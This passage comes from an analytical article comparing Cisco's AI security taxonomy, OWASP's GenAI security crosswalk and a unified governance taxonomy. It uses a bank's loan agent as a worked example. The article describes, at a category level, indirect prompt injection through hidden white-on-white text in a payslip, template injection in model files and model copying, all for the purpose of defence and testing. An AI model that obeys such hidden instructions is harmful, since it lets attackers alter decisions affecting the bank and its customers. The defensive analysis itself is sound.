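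Cisco's security product, AI Defense, scans models, attacks them to find weaknesses and filters their inputs and outputs. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reports that the company was mapping the product to the new taxonomy. Amy Chang, the framework's lead author, told Axios, "We just found the existing frameworks to be insufficient." Cisco calls the framework vendor-agnostic, and anyone can use its categories. But a bank that used them to choose a security product would probably find that Cisco's matched them unusually well.

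### OWASP's table

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk*, dated 1 September 2026, matches 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, the EU AI Act and several from NIST and ISO.

*GenAI Security Crosswalk*, by Guilherme Junior, describes an earlier version that covered 41 vulnerabilities: ten from the list for language model applications, ten from the list for agents, and 21 from a list on data security. Each file pairs one list with one framework and lists the controls in that framework that address each vulnerability. The bank could open the file on DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, and look up prompt injection.

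Starting every comparison from an OWASP list saves a lot of work. The four OWASP lists and 25 frameworks make 29 documents, and comparing every pair would take 29 × 28 / 2 = 406 tables. Comparing only the lists with the frameworks takes at most 4 × 25 = 100. Someone still has to fill in 51 × 25 = 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework and keep them up to date.

### A hidden instruction in both

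For the payslip with white text on a white background, the two approaches lead roughly here:

| Question | Cisco's taxonomy | OWASP's crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| What does the attacker want? | Goal hijacking, OB-001 | Agent goal hijack, ASI01 on the list for agents |
| How does the attacker do it? | Indirect prompt injection, AITech-1.2 | Prompt injection, LLM01 on the list for language models |
| Which variant is it? | Obfuscation, 1.2.2, or image-text injection, 1.4.1, if the payslip is a scan | No numbered variants |
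| What should the bank do? | No full set of controls in the first release | The controls matched to the entry in each framework the bank uses |

Cisco's version describes the attack more precisely. An engineer who reads down to image-text injection may realise that the agent also needs testing with scanned payslips. With OWASP's version, the engineer reaches controls sooner, and those controls come from documents the bank's auditors already know.

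Cisco has turned to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, for controls. Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that the standard would incorporate the risks in Cisco's framework. They match direct prompt injection to three of AIUC-1's requirements: outside testing of the system's resistance to attack (B001), detection of adversarial inputs (B002) and real-time filtering of inputs (B005). None of the three limits what an agent may do after a malicious instruction gets through. Chang and colleagues also promised a detailed crosswalk between the two documents. Cisco wrote its framework to unify the others, but a company still needs a crosswalk before it can act on it.

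OWASP's crosswalk has the opposite weakness of spreading one attack over several entries. In a set of tests that accompanied the earlier version, a single stage of injection attacks counts towards LLM01, ASI01 and DSGAI04, the data list's entry on poisoning. These entries overlap but are not equivalent, since prompt injection is a method, goal hijacking is something it can achieve, and poisoning often involves no instructions. An auditor who found failures under all three might report three weaknesses when the bank has only one.

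The tests do set a pass mark, which NIST's framework and ETSI's standard lack. The threshold for that stage is 5%, which apparently means that up to one hidden instruction in 20 may succeed.

### Upkeep

Cisco's numbering was already inconsistent when the framework came out. AITech-1.3 is multi-agent prompt injection in the main text of the December report but goal manipulation in the appendix. The main text recommends objective OB-005, "System Manipulation", to companies working on Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but the appendix lists OB-005 as "Persistence". *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* (Chang, 2026) uses the number 9.1.3 for both code obfuscation and unauthorised network access. These mistakes are small, but people adopt a shared taxonomy so that each code will mean the same thing to everyone.

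The taxonomy in Cisco's *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework* is the company's second, and the paper calls it "reimagined". Cisco's earlier *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy* presented its scheme as the first to combine security and safety risks.

The older frameworks also didn't go away. Cisco's taxonomy refers to ATLAS, OWASP and NIST, and Cisco advertises in its AI Defense data sheet that it maps the product's findings to all three. Customers evidently still want results in those terms. A bank that adopted Cisco's framework would probably have to keep using the others too.

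A table of equivalents goes out of date whenever one of its sources changes. For example, the research organisation RAND matched continuous monitoring for unusual inputs and outputs to OWASP's LLM04, which at the time meant model denial of service. In OWASP's 2025 edition, LLM04 meant data and model poisoning, and the fourth risk in the 2026 edition is the supply chain. Anyone who matched RAND's table to the current list by number would conclude that monitoring a model's inputs and outputs protects against a compromised supplier.

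An entry's scope can also change while its number stays the same. Prompt injection is still LLM01, but Invicti reports that the 2026 entry also covers attacks that cross between text and other media, and instructions that persist in an agent's memory. A control matched to the 2025 entry may therefore address only part of the new one. According to SC Media, OWASP also matched the 2026 list itself to nine outside frameworks, so its volunteers must keep two sets of matches consistent.

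Guilherme Junior describes a program that checks the sources every week and opens a task when it finds a change. This helps, though a person still has to decide whether each match holds. On the same page, Junior urges readers to comply with the EU AI Act "before August 2026", a deadline the EU has since postponed for high-risk systems, and gives the number of frameworks as 16, 20 and 23 in different places.

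### Matches that are only partial

Cisco's references to other frameworks show how a match can mislead. Chang's slides include template injection, in which an attacker hides code in a template stored with a model file. The code can run when someone uses the file. The slides match this attack to OWASP's and MITRE's entries for prompt injection and to NIST's for targeted poisoning. But the bank would have to scan the model file to find the code, because a filter that searches payslips for hidden instructions would do nothing against it.

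Another entry is weight reconstruction, a way of copying a model. The slides match it to an ATLAS technique called Manipulate AI Model, whose name suggests changing a model instead of copying one. They give "N/A" for NIST, although NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists model extraction. Four of the ten entries on model files have no NIST equivalent. Some of those blanks are correct, because NIST leaves ordinary break-ins to conventional cybersecurity, and a blank is more useful to the bank than a forced match.

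Partial matches become less reliable when people chain them together. Suppose entry A covers attacks 1 to 4, entry B covers attacks 3 to 6, and entry C covers attacks 5 to 8. A and B share two attacks, and so do B and C, but A and C share none, so it would be a mistake to match A to C through B. OWASP's design makes this mistake easy. If a bank already has a control from an ISO standard and wants to know whether that control satisfies the EU AI Act, the quickest way to check is through an OWASP entry that may only partly overlap with each.

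Labeling each match in a crosswalk as identical, broader, narrower or overlapping can reduce the problem. FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, describes one of its own mappings as "one-way and lossy" and warns that the matched items are not equivalent to its controls. RAND adds a sentence to its matches explaining how the measure helps, so readers can at least dispute the reasoning.

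Gaps in the source lists are harder to repair. OWASP's crosswalk starts from lists about generative AI, and the loan model is not generative. The data list has entries for poisoning and inference attacks, which come close to the problems of the clerk and the past borrowers. But none of its 21 entries, all given in OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*, is about a broker evading a scoring model. ATLAS, one of the 25 frameworks, covers evasion, but the table runs from OWASP to ATLAS, so it omits any ATLAS technique with no OWASP counterpart. Ogbanufe and Agrawal found that OWASP and ATLAS match unevenly.

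A coverage score can hide all of this. The crosswalk's web application lets a company tick the frameworks it follows and see which vulnerabilities remain. If the bank has a matching control for each of the ten language model risks, its coverage is 100%, even if each control stops only three attacks in ten. The earlier version labeled scores by the evidence behind them, from "Self-Assessed" to "Tool-Validated". But the highest label required evidence for only 20 of the 41 entries, and a compliance report counted as evidence, as did the results of simulated attacks.

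### The same choice in policy

A bad match between policy frameworks can have legal consequences. In August 2026, Dhiman proposed a single governance taxonomy for the NIST framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. It has 38 controls, and independent auditors can certify a company against it.

Consultants and researchers have published many tables that match the three frameworks. Dhiman argues that these tables hide differences that no mapping can remove. An ISO certificate shows that the bank has a sound management system, but not that the loan model meets Article 15 of the Act, because the Act regulates individual systems. Once the EU adopts official standards tied to the Act, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. Dhiman calls treating a certificate as proof before then "a category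 error with liability consequences".

The three can also lead to different conclusions about the same model. Credit scoring is high-risk under the Act because it is on a list of high-risk uses, but a bank that measured the risk in context, as NIST recommends, might find it modest. Dhiman would have the bank record both conclusions, along with the one from its ISO assessment, so that it never treats a low risk measurement as a substitute for a legal duty.

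The proposal combines merging with mapping. It compares the three documents on five layers: their purpose, what they govern, how they define risk, their controls, and the evidence they produce. It then sorts the controls into eight domains, such as data governance, human oversight, and robustness and security. Each control keeps a link back to the article, clause or outcome it came from and a link forward to the document that proves the bank carried it out. In credit scoring, one of Dhiman's two worked examples, the certifier, the bank's own risk managers and the EU regulator would all use the same model documentation, bias and performance tests, decision logs, and assessment of the system's effect on fundamental rights.

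This would save the bank from writing the same document three times, and the domains should stay the same when the law changes. They did when the EU postponed the high-risk duties, for example. But the domains are far broader than actual attacks. The hidden instruction in the payslip falls somewhere within robustness and security, perhaps also under suppliers, but neither heading is specific enough to prompt the bank to test for it. Dhiman acknowledges that all three documents cover agents only partially.

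The comparison also leaves room for interpretation, since Dhiman lists the subject of the NIST framework as the risk-management function in one table and as the AI system and its social context in another. Dhiman also cites an earlier scheme that merged the same three documents into 12 controls for transport systems, so companies now have two unified taxonomies to choose from.

### The evidence so far

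No published study seems to have tested whether a company becomes harder to attack after it adopts Cisco's framework or OWASP's crosswalk. Dhiman's taxonomy has had no field trial either. Dhiman suggests applying it to real systems and counting the duplicated controls it removes and the gaps it reveals. Those counts would show whether the taxonomy saves effort and finds missing controls, but not whether fewer attacks succeed.

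Guilherme Junior reports that removing human oversight raises the severity of the ten agent risks by an average of 1.79 points and moves seven of them from "high" to "critical". These numbers come from scoring each risk with and without supervision, not from attacking supervised and unsupervised agents. They therefore reflect a judgement about how much oversight matters and aren't evidence of its effect.

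In Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' comparison of threat-modelling methods, ThreatFinderAI, which searches several catalogues, found no more of OWASP's categories than ADMIn, which has only its own list of attacks. This is only an indirect hint about combined frameworks, because the result comes from one system and the study wasn't designed to test them.

Researchers can test individual measures more easily. *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* (Wilson, 2025) used automated tests during software development to evaluate one ATLAS mitigation against prompt injection. The bank could check a crosswalk the same way, by adding the controls that OWASP's table lists for prompt injection one at a time to a copy of the payslip agent and counting how many hidden instructions still change the income figure. Two specialists could also separately classify 50 of the table's matches as identical, partial or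 wrong, at little cost. If they often disagreed, the bank would know not to present a match to an auditor as proof.

Until someone runs such tests, the table of equivalents is the safer choice for the bank because the bank can stop using it without renaming anything in its own records. Cisco's subtechniques are still worth using as a list of attacks to try on the agent, starting with a scanned payslip.
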